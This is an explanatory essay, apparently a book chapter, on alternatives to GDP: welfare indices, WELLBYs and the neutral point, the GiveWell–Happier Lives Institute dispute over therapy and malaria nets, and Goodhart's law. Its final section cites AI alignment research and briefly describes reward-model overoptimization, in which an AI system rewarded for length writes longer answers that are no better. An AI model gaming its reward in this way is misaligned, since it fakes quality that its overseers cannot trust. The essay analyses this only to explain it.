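### Jones and Klenow's single number

Some economists have tried to correct GDP while keeping the convenience of a single figure. In *Beyond GDP?* (2010, final version 2016), Jones and Klenow combine consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. They imagine someone about to live a random life in a country, not knowing whether it will be rich or poor, long or short. They then ask what share of American consumption, λ, would make a random life in the United States as good for this person as one in France, if American working hours, inequality and death rates stayed the same.

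In the simplest version of their model:

ln λ = u × (e − e_US) / e_US + ln(c / c_US) + (v − v_US) − (σ² − σ²_US) / 2

The four terms cover life expectancy (e), average consumption (c), the value of leisure (v) and inequality, measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption (σ). The value of a year of life in the country is u, so a longer life counts for more where life is better. Inequality lowers the score because the model uses the same logarithmic curve as the Green Book, on which a poor person's loss outweighs a rich person's equal gain.

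For 13 countries, Jones and Klenow used household surveys and a more detailed version that also covers inequality in working hours. In 2005, France's GDP per person was 67% of the American figure. The table adds one adjustment at a time:

| Adjustment | France | United States | French score so far (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | | | 67 |
| Share of income consumed | 79% | 90% | 58 |
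| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | 67 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | 73 |
| Inequality in consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 81 |
| Inequality in hours worked (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | 92 |

On this measure, most of the gap between France and the United States disappears. Many poorer countries look worse than they do by GDP, because people there die younger and, in some of them, inequality is extreme.

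The score of 92 depends on several choices. Jones and Klenow weighed years of life against consumption by valuing the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $6 million. Across the 13 countries, the typical gap between welfare and GDP is 35% on this assumption, 30% at $5 million and 40% at $7 million. Jones and Klenow also assumed that everyone has the same preferences, and they counted every waking hour outside paid work as leisure or housework, even for people who want a job and can't find one. Life satisfaction surveys suggest that unemployment is very bad for people. Illness, the environment, public safety and political freedom don't directly enter the score.

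The comparison with Malawi, where life expectancy was about 50, depends most on how the model values the missing years of life. American welfare is 106 times as high as Malawi's if the model values those years at what a year is worth in Malawi, where consumption is very low, and 796 times as high if it uses what a year is worth in the United States. Jones and Klenow used the lower figure in their main results as the conservative choice, although they admit that it seems extreme for such short lives to make so little difference.

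Their welfare score has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person. Consumption makes up most of GDP and is also the main ingredient of the score, so the two were bound to be similar, which weakens the correlation as a defence of GDP. The correlation is also compatible with large errors. GDP per person varies by a factor of more than 64 across the 13 countries, so a typical gap of 35% between the two measures barely lowers the correlation. Few policies change a country's welfare by close to 35%, so a score can rank countries well and still be too coarse to choose between budgets.

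### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The High-Level Expert Group, whose members include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, published its answer on May 7, 2026. It proposes a dashboard, meaning a set of figures that governments report side by side without adding them up:

| Part of the dashboard | Number of indicators | Examples |
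|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, time spent on unpaid care and housework |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

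Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. Several cover things that GDP omits, such as housework and the state of nature. The dashboard leaves out GDP because the group wants governments to report the two side by side.

### Why a dashboard gives no verdict

The expert group acknowledges that when some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. A dashboard can rank one option above another only if that option is at least as good on every indicator, which will almost never happen with 31 indicators. If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, the chance of all 31 moving in the same direction would be about one in a billion. Real indicators often move together, which makes agreement more likely, but any option that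 costs money or leaves some people worse off is likely to worsen at least one of them.

To get a verdict, someone has to set weights. Suppose two countries have changed as follows over a decade, with each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Income | Health | Clean air | Equal weights | Health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +6 | +1 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Country B | +1 | +3 | +1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

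Country A made more progress if the weights are equal, but country B did if health counts double. The data do not show which weights are right.

The EQ-5D has the same structure on a small scale. A patient's five answers are a dashboard, and ranking state 21111 against state 12111 requires a value set. Nobody has produced one for the UN's 31 indicators.

The expert group describes several ways to set the weights. Analysts can derive them from statistical patterns in the data, but this only hides the value judgments. They can weight everything equally, as the UN does in its Human Development Index, which is easy to explain but arbitrary. They can ask experts or the public, but the result then depends on who takes part and on the wording of the questions. Or they can infer the weights from people's preferences, for example by measuring how strongly each indicator predicts life satisfaction.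 That would largely turn the dashboard into a forecast of life satisfaction, and it would raise the same doubts about what people's answers to life satisfaction questions mean.

The group considered two headline numbers. One would adjust household income for inequality, raising a country's score if inequality is below a fixed reference level and lowering it if inequality is above that level. The other would also lower the score for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. Researchers have estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life, but not for several of the other areas. The members couldn't agree to recommend either number.

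Governments can't agree on a headline number either. Spain, which has helped lead the talks since they began in May, collected more than 160 submissions over the summer. In the resulting paper, circulated on September 4, some participants want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index, according to a United Nations update (2026). Some countries already use part of the dashboard, and Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026), in the United Nations University commentary *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, expects the process may take years.

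## One budget scored by each metric

A single metric avoids the dashboard's problem because it always gives a ranking, but two metrics can rank the same options differently. Suppose the ministry can afford one of three programs, all of which cost the same:

- Program A prevents ten deaths. Each person lives for another 40 years, with a health weight of 0.9 and a life satisfaction of 5. It adds £0.5 million to the country's output.
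- Program B gives 1,000 people therapy, which raises their health weight by 0.1 and their life satisfaction by 0.8 points for one year. It adds £0.8 million.
- Program C gives 1,000 people job training, which raises their life satisfaction by 0.1 points for three years. It adds £3 million.

To count the WELLBYs from program A, the ministry also needs a neutral point, the life satisfaction score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for the person. The table uses three possible values for it.

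| | QALYs | GDP | WELLBYs, neutral point 0 | WELLBYs, neutral point 2 | WELLBYs, neutral point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: saving lives | 360 | £0.5m | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| B: therapy | 100 | £0.8m | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| C: job training | 0 | £3m | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Program A scores highest on QALYs, and program C scores highest on GDP. On WELLBYs, A scores highest if the neutral point is 0 or 2, and B scores highest if it is 4.

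The figures in the table are not discounted. Discounting would reduce A's totals most because its benefits last for 40 years. At NICE's rate of 3.5%, those 40 years count as about 22. A would still lead on QALYs, with 199, but at a neutral point of 2 it would have 663 WELLBYs and fall behind B.

### Why the neutral point matters only when lives are at stake

The neutral point doesn't affect the scores of programs B and C, because everyone they help is alive either way. If therapy raises someone's life satisfaction from 5 to 5.8 and the neutral point is N, the gain is:

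(5.8 − N) − (5 − N) = 0.8

Without program A, ten people would be dead, and the dead don't answer surveys. An analyst has to choose a score for being dead, and that score is the neutral point. Each year of life that A adds is then worth 5 − N, and its total is:

10 × 40 × (5 − N) = 400 × (5 − N)

Raising the neutral point by one point lowers program A's score by 400 WELLBYs. A and B tie when the neutral point is 3, and if it were above 5, the ministry would count saving the ten people as a harm.

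QALYs also have a neutral point, a health weight of 0, but it is already built into the weights the ministry adds up. The life satisfaction scale has no marked neutral point.

### Where people put the neutral point

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05. The last column of the table applies each one to program A, which needs more than 800 WELLBYs to beat therapy.

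| What the researchers asked about | Neutral point | Respondents | WELLBYs from program A |
|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 1,776 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 1,496 |
| Time trade-offs | 2.00 | 75, UK | 1,200 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 1,044 |
| When people would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 1,004 |
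| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 984 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK | −120 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | −420 |

Questions that mention death or a life worth living produce low answers, and questions about a neutral level of well-being produce high ones. At the average answer, 2.82, program A produces 872 WELLBYs, slightly more than therapy. But it is hard to say what this average measures, because it combines answers to different questions. Most of the samples are tiny, and the two estimates with the largest samples come from an unpublished survey. The Treasury's economists thought the time trade-off study's result was too high. Dupret and Plant advise against citing that study on its own, partly because nobody can get hold of the paper.

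Theory doesn't settle where the neutral point is either. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad for the person living it, even one of constant agony. A neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, seems natural for someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that saving the average Rwandan makes things worse, because average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3. *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant and McGuire's 2022 study for the Happier Lives Institute, notes that 90% of Rwandans call themselves happy or very happy. A number between 0 and 5 can avoid both conclusions, but nobody has a good argument for choosing 2 over 3.

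Dupret and Plant suspect that the right neutral point depends on what well-being is. If well-being is feeling happy, a life is worth continuing when it contains more happiness than unhappiness, which suggests a neutral point in the middle of a happiness scale. If it is people's own judgement of their lives, each person may be entitled to set their own neutral point. A survey average then makes more sense, though using one would override the neutral point of anyone who differs from the average.

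### Converting health into satisfaction

The ministry might hope to remove the conflict between QALYs and WELLBYs by converting one into the other. The Treasury's conversion, with full health at 8 and being dead at 1, makes a QALY worth seven WELLBYs. Applied to the three programs, this gives different totals from counting satisfaction directly:

| | QALYs × 7 | WELLBYs counted directly, neutral point 1 |
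|---|---|---|
| A: saving lives | 2,520 | 1,600 |
| B: therapy | 700 | 800 |
| C: job training | 0 | 300 |

The conversion works only if satisfaction rises and falls with health. It predicts that someone with a health weight of 0.9 will rate their life at 7.3, but the people in program A rate theirs at 5, perhaps because they are poor or lonely. Job training adds nothing to the converted totals because it improves people's lives without changing their health.

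The two scales also give conflicting results for real people. Plant and McGuire cite a study of older Swedes in which 1.8% had negative health weights. Of these people, 45% said they were happy or fairly happy.

### How bad death is for the person who dies

Even with an agreed neutral point, program A's score assumes that dying costs a person everything they would have had in the years they lose. Philosophers call this view deprivationism:

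loss = (well-being − neutral point) × years of life lost

Adding up QALYs or WELLBYs in the usual way makes death count as worst for the youngest, who have the most years ahead of them. It also requires a sharp line at which death starts to be bad. If that line is birth, the loss jumps from zero just before birth to an enormous amount just after.

The time-relative interest account, associated with the philosopher Jeff McMahan, makes the loss grow gradually. On this view, death is worse for people with stronger psychological connections to their future selves, such as memories, plans and traits of character that will last. A baby has few of these, so its death is a smaller loss to it than an older child's would be:

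loss = (well-being − neutral point) × years of life lost × strength of connection

The result depends heavily on the age at which the connection is complete. Plant and McGuire take a five-year-old who would live for 65 more years. All 65 years count if the connection is complete at 5, but they count as 21 if it is complete at 15 and as 12 if at 25. Suppose the ten people in program A are five years old. With full connection at 15 and a neutral point of 2, A's 1,200 WELLBYs fall to about 390, well below therapy's 800. With full connection at 25, A's 360 QALYs fall to about 66, so therapy scores higher on QALYs as well.

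A standard objection to this account is the case of a pregnant woman who could treat her own illness with a drug that causes severe birth defects. The fetus has almost no connection to its later self, so the account implies that she would do little wrong by taking the drug, but most people think she should not take it.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist. Epicureans accept that dying can hurt and that the bereaved suffer. But they ask when the harm of death happens, since the person hasn't suffered it before death and no longer exists to suffer it afterwards. They also point out that nobody regrets the time before they were born. Deprivationists answer that a loss doesn't have to be felt, because death is bad in comparison with the life the person would otherwise have had. On the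 Epicurean view, program A scores no QALYs, and its only WELLBYs come from its effects on other people. Using Plant and McGuire's rough estimate of 7 WELLBYs of grief per death, those effects total about 70 WELLBYs.

Few people accept this in full, but official statistics have moved between the other two views. Early versions of the Global Burden of Disease, a study that compares the harm done by diseases worldwide, counted death at age 10 as the worst. A later version counted an infant's death as worse than a 10-year-old's.

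### Therapy and malaria nets

Two charity evaluators have had almost exactly this argument about real programs. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, and the Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. The Happier Lives Institute argued that therapy could match or beat nets on life satisfaction. GiveWell, which recommends the malaria charity, published an estimate in March 2023 that therapy was about a quarter as valuable as nets.

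The two sides roughly agreed about nets. Plant and McGuire assumed that the average person who dies of malaria is 20, would otherwise have lived to 70, and would have had a life satisfaction of 4.95. Preventing the death is worth 50 × (4.95 − N) WELLBYs, where N is the neutral point, and costs $3,000. With N at 0 and a little added for avoided grief and higher incomes, nets produce 90 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell used similar assumptions with a neutral point of 0.5 and got 70.

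The two sides disagreed about therapy at almost every step of the calculation. Trials of therapy usually measure depression rather than life satisfaction, so both sides started with the change in depression, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation shows how much people's scores normally vary). They multiplied that change by the number of years it lasts, added an estimate of the effect on the rest of the household, and converted the total into points of life satisfaction.

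| | Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | GiveWell, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person treated (standard deviations × years) | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Benefit to each other household member, as a share of this | 53% | 15% |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated, including household | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

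GiveWell lowered the estimated effect on the person treated because patients may tell researchers what they want to hear, journals favor positive results, and programs tend to get worse as they grow. It also doubted that the benefits of a four-to-eight-week course would last as long as the institute thought. The household figure came from three small studies, and the institute had recorded the parents' depression as falling in one of them when it had risen. Correcting that error alone cut the household share from 53% to 38%.

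To convert depression scores into life satisfaction, the institute assumed that a one-standard-deviation improvement in depression goes with a one-standard-deviation improvement in life satisfaction, or 2.17 points. Plant and McGuire said they weren't sure this was justified. GiveWell took off 10% because five interventions with data on both outcomes had shown a slightly smaller effect on well-being than on depression. It also doubted that a person with no symptoms of depression is necessarily satisfied with their life. It took off another 20% because people selected for depression probably vary less in life satisfaction than the whole population does. GiveWell called these adjustments highly subjective and said direct evidence could change its mind.

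GiveWell also checked the answers against intuition. The institute's figures implied that treating 19 people is as good as preventing the death of a child under five, which GiveWell found hard to accept. GiveWell's own figures implied 137 people. This check has the same weakness as the Oregon commissioners' reaction to their list, because a surprising result can mean that either the calculation or the intuition is wrong. GiveWell acknowledged this and said it was unsure how much weight to give such comparisons.

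In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the Happier Lives Institute objects that the lower figure for therapy came from seven adjustments by researchers rather than from new evidence. The institute considers about half of the total reduction supported or at least plausible, but rejects the cuts for household benefits and duration. It also complains that GiveWell used the assumptions most favorable to saving lives without telling readers that other reasonable views could reverse the ranking.

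Whether they do depends on how well therapy works. The table uses Plant and McGuire's figures for nets and assumes deprivationism. It shows which program leads under three estimates for therapy: the institute's 2022 estimate (77 WELLBYs per $1,000), its current one (40) and GiveWell's (17).

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from nets per $1,000 | Therapy at 77 | Therapy at 40 | Therapy at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
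| 0 | 90 | Nets | Nets | Nets |
| 1 | 73 | Therapy | Nets | Nets |
| 2 | 56 | Therapy | Nets | Nets |
| 3 | 39 | Therapy | Therapy | Nets |
| 4 | 23 | Therapy | Therapy | Nets |
| 5 | 6 | Therapy | Therapy | Therapy |

If GiveWell is right about therapy, its low neutral point hardly matters, because nets beat therapy unless the neutral point is above about 4.3. Nets still score 26 under a middle version of the time-relative interest account, with a neutral point of 2.5 and full connection at age 15. Only a very high neutral point or a view close to Epicureanism would reverse GiveWell's ranking. The institute's objection is much stronger if we use the institute's own estimates.

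### Where the two evaluators stand now

The institute has since revised its figure for therapy several times. In 2023, *Talking through depression* cut it from 62 WELLBYs per $1,000 to 30, using a smaller estimate of household benefits and a discount for publication bias. McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2024), in *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, raised it to 40 after reviewing 84 trials of therapy in low- and middle-income countries.

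That estimate works out at 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated, practically the same as GiveWell's 1.8. The two sides used different evidence, so the match may be partly luck. The remaining gap between 17 and 40 comes entirely from the cost of treatment, which accountants can check and which is $105 in GiveWell's calculation and $44.56 in the institute's.

The evidence on StrongMinds itself is still weak. The only published randomized trial involving the charity, by Baird and colleagues, found very small effects. On that trial alone, therapy would produce 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than giving poor people cash. The Happier Lives Institute gives the trial only about 20% of the weight in its estimate (*Baird et al. and StrongMinds FAQ*). The trial tested a pilot for adolescents, run by a partner organization with inexperienced youth leaders, and 44% of the participants never came to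 a session, compared with 4% in the charity's normal program. These are good reasons to discount the trial, but the estimate then rests mostly on studies of other programs and on the charity's own monitoring. StrongMinds is raising money for a new trial, and the institute says it would seriously reconsider its recommendation if that trial found similarly small effects.

There has been less progress on how to value a death. In 2023, the Happier Lives Institute named the Against Malaria Foundation a top charity, alongside StrongMinds. The institute now lists the foundation in *Charities we don’t currently recommend*, with no WELLBY figure and the verdict "Depends on how you value saving lives". It plans to revisit its analysis of malaria nets. GiveWell still had the foundation among its top recommendations in November 2025. The method for converting mental health scores into WELLBYs is also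 unfinished, since the institute's *Research agenda for 2026* (2026) still includes a project on it.

With therapy at 40 and the 2022 figures for nets, the two programs tie at a neutral point of about 2.9, almost exactly the average of the eight surveys. The figures for nets are old and may change. But if they are roughly right, the choice between the two charities depends on the neutral point, for which survey estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05.

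### When all the facts are known

GiveWell also scored therapy with disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a health measure similar to the QALY that counts losses instead of gains. By this measure, therapy was about 20% as valuable as nets, compared with 25% on life satisfaction. The assumptions about how well therapy works therefore mattered far more to GiveWell's results than the choice of metric.

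The effects of the three invented programs, by contrast, are known exactly, so no trial or audit could change the result. The metrics still rank the programs differently. A minister who prefers program C for its £3 million and an official who prefers program A for its 360 QALYs agree about what both programs do, but disagree about whether ten people's lives matter more than £2.5 million of extra output.

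Counting how many metrics favor each program wouldn't resolve this, because someone has to decide which metrics to count. At a neutral point of 2, program A wins on two of the three metrics. Adding DALYs would probably give it a third win, but only because DALYs measure much the same thing as QALYs. Adding household income might likewise add a win for C.

An official who is unsure which view is right faces a similar choice. Suppose she has 60% confidence in deprivationism with a neutral point of 2, and 40% in Epicurus's view. Plant and McGuire describe three ways to handle such uncertainty. If she acts on the view she finds most likely, she funds program A. If she weights A's score under each view by her confidence in that view, ignoring grief, A gets 0.6 × 1,200 = 720 WELLBYs, which is less than therapy's score, so she funds therapy. If she divides the budget in proportion to her confidence,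 60% goes to A and 40% to therapy.

There may still be a right answer. There may be a true neutral point that philosophers and survey researchers haven't found yet, and few people would defend GDP as the way to decide whether ten people live. But the ministry can't treat choosing a metric as a technical step before the real decision. Once it knows what the three programs do, announcing that it will fund whichever adds most to GDP is the same as choosing job training.

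## What optimization does to an imperfect measure

Some errors in a metric hardly matter when the ministry uses it to rank three programs. The same errors can decide which program wins if the ministry searches thousands of possible programs for the highest score, or pays hospitals and charities to raise the score.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far been most stably related to national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals might explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures countries had chosen as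 targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a stable statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than theory. He later said that it often holds because people change their behavior to meet a target, and because the authorities who set the target want to claim success and so may overlook manipulation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording, about measures that become targets, in 1997.

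The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law in the 1970s, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says it arguably came first. He argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the thing measured, as well as the loss of a useful measure that Goodhart's law describes. If teachers drill pupils in the answers to a test, the scores no longer show what the pupils know, and the pupils probably learn less as well.

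### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. These four ways often occur together but call for different responses.

Choosing the option with the highest score also selects for error. Suppose the ministry has trials of many programs, whose true effects on life satisfaction average 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.1. A small pilot of one program shows a gain of 0.5, with a typical error of 0.2. A large trial of another shows a gain of 0.35, with a typical error of 0.05. The pilot has the higher score, but more of it is probably luck. If effects and errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best estimate of a program's effect is:

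estimate = average + (measured effect − average) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the errors. The estimate is 0.18 for the pilot and 0.30 for the large trial, so the ministry should choose that trial's program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act in, says this failure seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides the correction. The correction can't remove the error, though. Any inexact measure overrates some options, and a search for high scores tends to find them.

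A relationship that holds in ordinary cases may also fail in extreme ones. England's health weights come from interviews in which people imagine ten years in a health state. With a weight of 0.3, forty years in severe pain count as 12 QALYs, the same as 12 years in full health. If each further year of pain is harder to bear than the last, this figure is too high, and a search for treatments with the largest totals will tend to find such long durations. The relationship may fail because the formula was always too simple, or because something changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The life satisfaction scale has such a boundary at 10, because people who already answer 10 can't report any improvement. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than selection for error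 because the change can be sharp.

Two things can rise together without one causing the other. Easterlin thought people in rich countries were more satisfied partly because strong institutions had made those countries both richer and better places to live. If he was right, a government that raises GDP another way, such as through longer working hours, shouldn't expect satisfaction to rise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk in AI training. Informative answers may tend to be long, but a system rewarded for length would write longer answers that are no better.

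Finally, people can game a measure. Suppose the ministry pays charities £13,000 for every WELLBY they produce. A charity could survey its clients just after a free lunch, or hint that its funding depends on their answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Someone with other goals can exploit a measure even without a bounty. A drug company that knows how NICE calculates QALYs could argue for whichever acceptable questionnaire shows the largest gain from its drug. Statistical corrections work less well against gaming than against random error, since people can adapt to them too.

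### When stronger selection helps and when it does harm

In the example of the two trials, selection for error was a manageable problem. Whether it stays manageable depends on how often the errors are enormous, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed mathematically. They start from a simple model:

score = true value + error

The ministry keeps only the options that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. How does the average true value of the remaining options change?

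The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in each of the two distributions. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. In the heavy-tailed example below, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, a power law. The normal distribution has a light tail, and its values are in standard deviations.

| | Normal distribution | Power law |
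|---|---|---|
| One value is extreme | Above 6: 1 in 1 billion | Above 20: 1 in 8,000 |
| Two independent values are both half as extreme | Both above 3: 1 in 550,000 | Both above 10: 1 in 1 million |

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error. A very high score usually comes from both being fairly high if they are normally distributed, but from one being enormous if they follow power laws. If only the errors have a heavy tail, the enormous part is almost always the error, so the highest scores are very little evidence of which options are good.

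El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases, assuming that an option's error is independent of its true value:

| True values | Errors | What happens as the ministry raises the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, but differences between top scores slowly become less informative |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
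| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Among the top options, higher scores go with lower true values |

A higher score can be a bad sign. Suppose the bar is 10 and the errors follow the power law above, so that errors larger than a given value average 1.5 times that value. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. If it passes, its error averages 13.5 and its score averages 14.5. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its score averages 15 if it passes. The worse option is less likely to pass, but it scores higher on average when it does.

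A strong correlation between score and true value is less reassuring than it sounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors have heavy tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than:

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation across all options. A correlation of 0.9 then justifies selecting only the top 49%, and 0.99 the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the ministry would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by contrast, a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the ministry is picking roughly the best option in 50 billion. Jones and Klenow's correlation of 0.98 between GDP and their welfare score would allow a cut to the top 20% on the heavy-tailed rule.

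El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an app that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the app shows. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the app, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8, yet the version with the highest measured score produced less than 2% of the true satisfaction of the best version. The simulation is very simplified, but the failure came from a single wrong assumption about how people adapt, and adaptation is also a weak point of life satisfaction surveys.

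### When errors depend on true value

Errors are unlikely to be independent of true value in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyzed two cases in which they are related. In one, true values and errors follow normal distributions around zero, and the true values vary more. Raising the bar then still helps. For a very high bar:

average true value ≈ bar × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

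Here a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is the covariance between them, which is positive if better options tend to have scores that are too high. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the average true value is about 80% of the bar when c is 0 and about 73% when c is 0.2. The ministry would overestimate the benefits in both cases, but it would still gain by choosing options with higher scores.

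In the other case, the errors have a heavy tail and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. As the bar rises, the average true value falls to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the bar divides the average true value by four at one setting, and by eight at another with a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this case to make a point, and nobody has shown that real policies resemble it. But it means that the damage depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

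Optimizing an imperfect measure can do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance for every option, but have heavier tails for worse options. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. An auditor who checked only the average and variance of the errors would miss the problem.

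### What happens to goods the measure omits

A metric with no random error can still do harm if it leaves something out. Suppose the ministry has 12 units of staff time to divide between health, jobs and community life. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit in an area adds less than the one before. The ministry's metric counts only health and jobs:

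metric = √health + √jobs

true value = √health + √jobs + √community

| Health | Jobs | Community life | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Moving staff out of community life helps at first, because that area was overstaffed relative to the others. Beyond an equal split, the metric keeps rising while true value falls. Taking the last two units from community life raises the metric by 0.43 and lowers true value by 0.99. If the ministry had started from the equal split, even the first step would have lowered true value.

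Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, more of any good is always better, but every good uses up limited shared resources. The metric covers only some of the goods and rises with each one it covers. If an optimizer fully maximizes the metric and settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could raise its score by giving up a little of an omitted good and using the freed resources for a good in the metric.

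Reducing an omitted good to its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. In the staffing example, true value can't fall below 4.90 through this process, because community life can't go below zero. For the harm to be unlimited, two further conditions have to hold:

1. For any level of true value, the possible states of the world that reach it lie within a bounded region. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
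2. At least one omitted good can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give one set of circumstances that guarantees the bounded region. Value and resource use are each summed separately across goods, every good always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the amount of a good increases. If the two numbered conditions hold, full optimization eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided the lowest possible level of the omitted good is low enough. This happens whichever goods the metric includes and whatever the method of optimization, as long as the metric omits something.

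### Stopping early and protecting what is left out

These results don't imply that the ministry should avoid metrics, because moderate optimization often helps. In the staffing example, the ministry could leave one unit for community life, get about 90% of the possible rise in its metric, and still be slightly better off than at the start (5.69 against 5.66). Even when true values are bounded and errors are heavy-tailed, true value rises at first as optimization increases, then falls.

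Stopping early works if someone can tell roughly where the peak is. The metric doesn't show this, because it rises steadily through the peak. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance, because they can't express the true goal as a formula and so can't know the tails of the error. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting a system's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point. This is sensible when overshooting could be catastrophic, but nobody can calculate the right margin without knowing the breaking point. Stopping too soon can also harm waiting patients if the metric is used to allocate a health budget.

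Another remedy is to forbid any change to the goods that the metric omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the metric correctly weighs the goods it covers. In the staffing example, this rule would prevent any improvement, because 8 units must stay in community life and the other 4 are already divided in the best way, with 2 for health and 2 for jobs. The rule also requires the ministry to protect goods it may not have thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

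### Updating and combining measures

The ministry could instead revise its metric as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the metric always covers the goods for which extra resources currently add the most value. In the staffing example, one more unit in an area that has x units adds value at a rate of about 1/(2√x):

| Division (health, jobs, community life) | Value of more health | Value of more jobs | Value of more community life |
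|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

A metric that covers health and jobs is right at the start. The ministry should stop at the equal split. If it has overshot that split, it should add community life to the metric.

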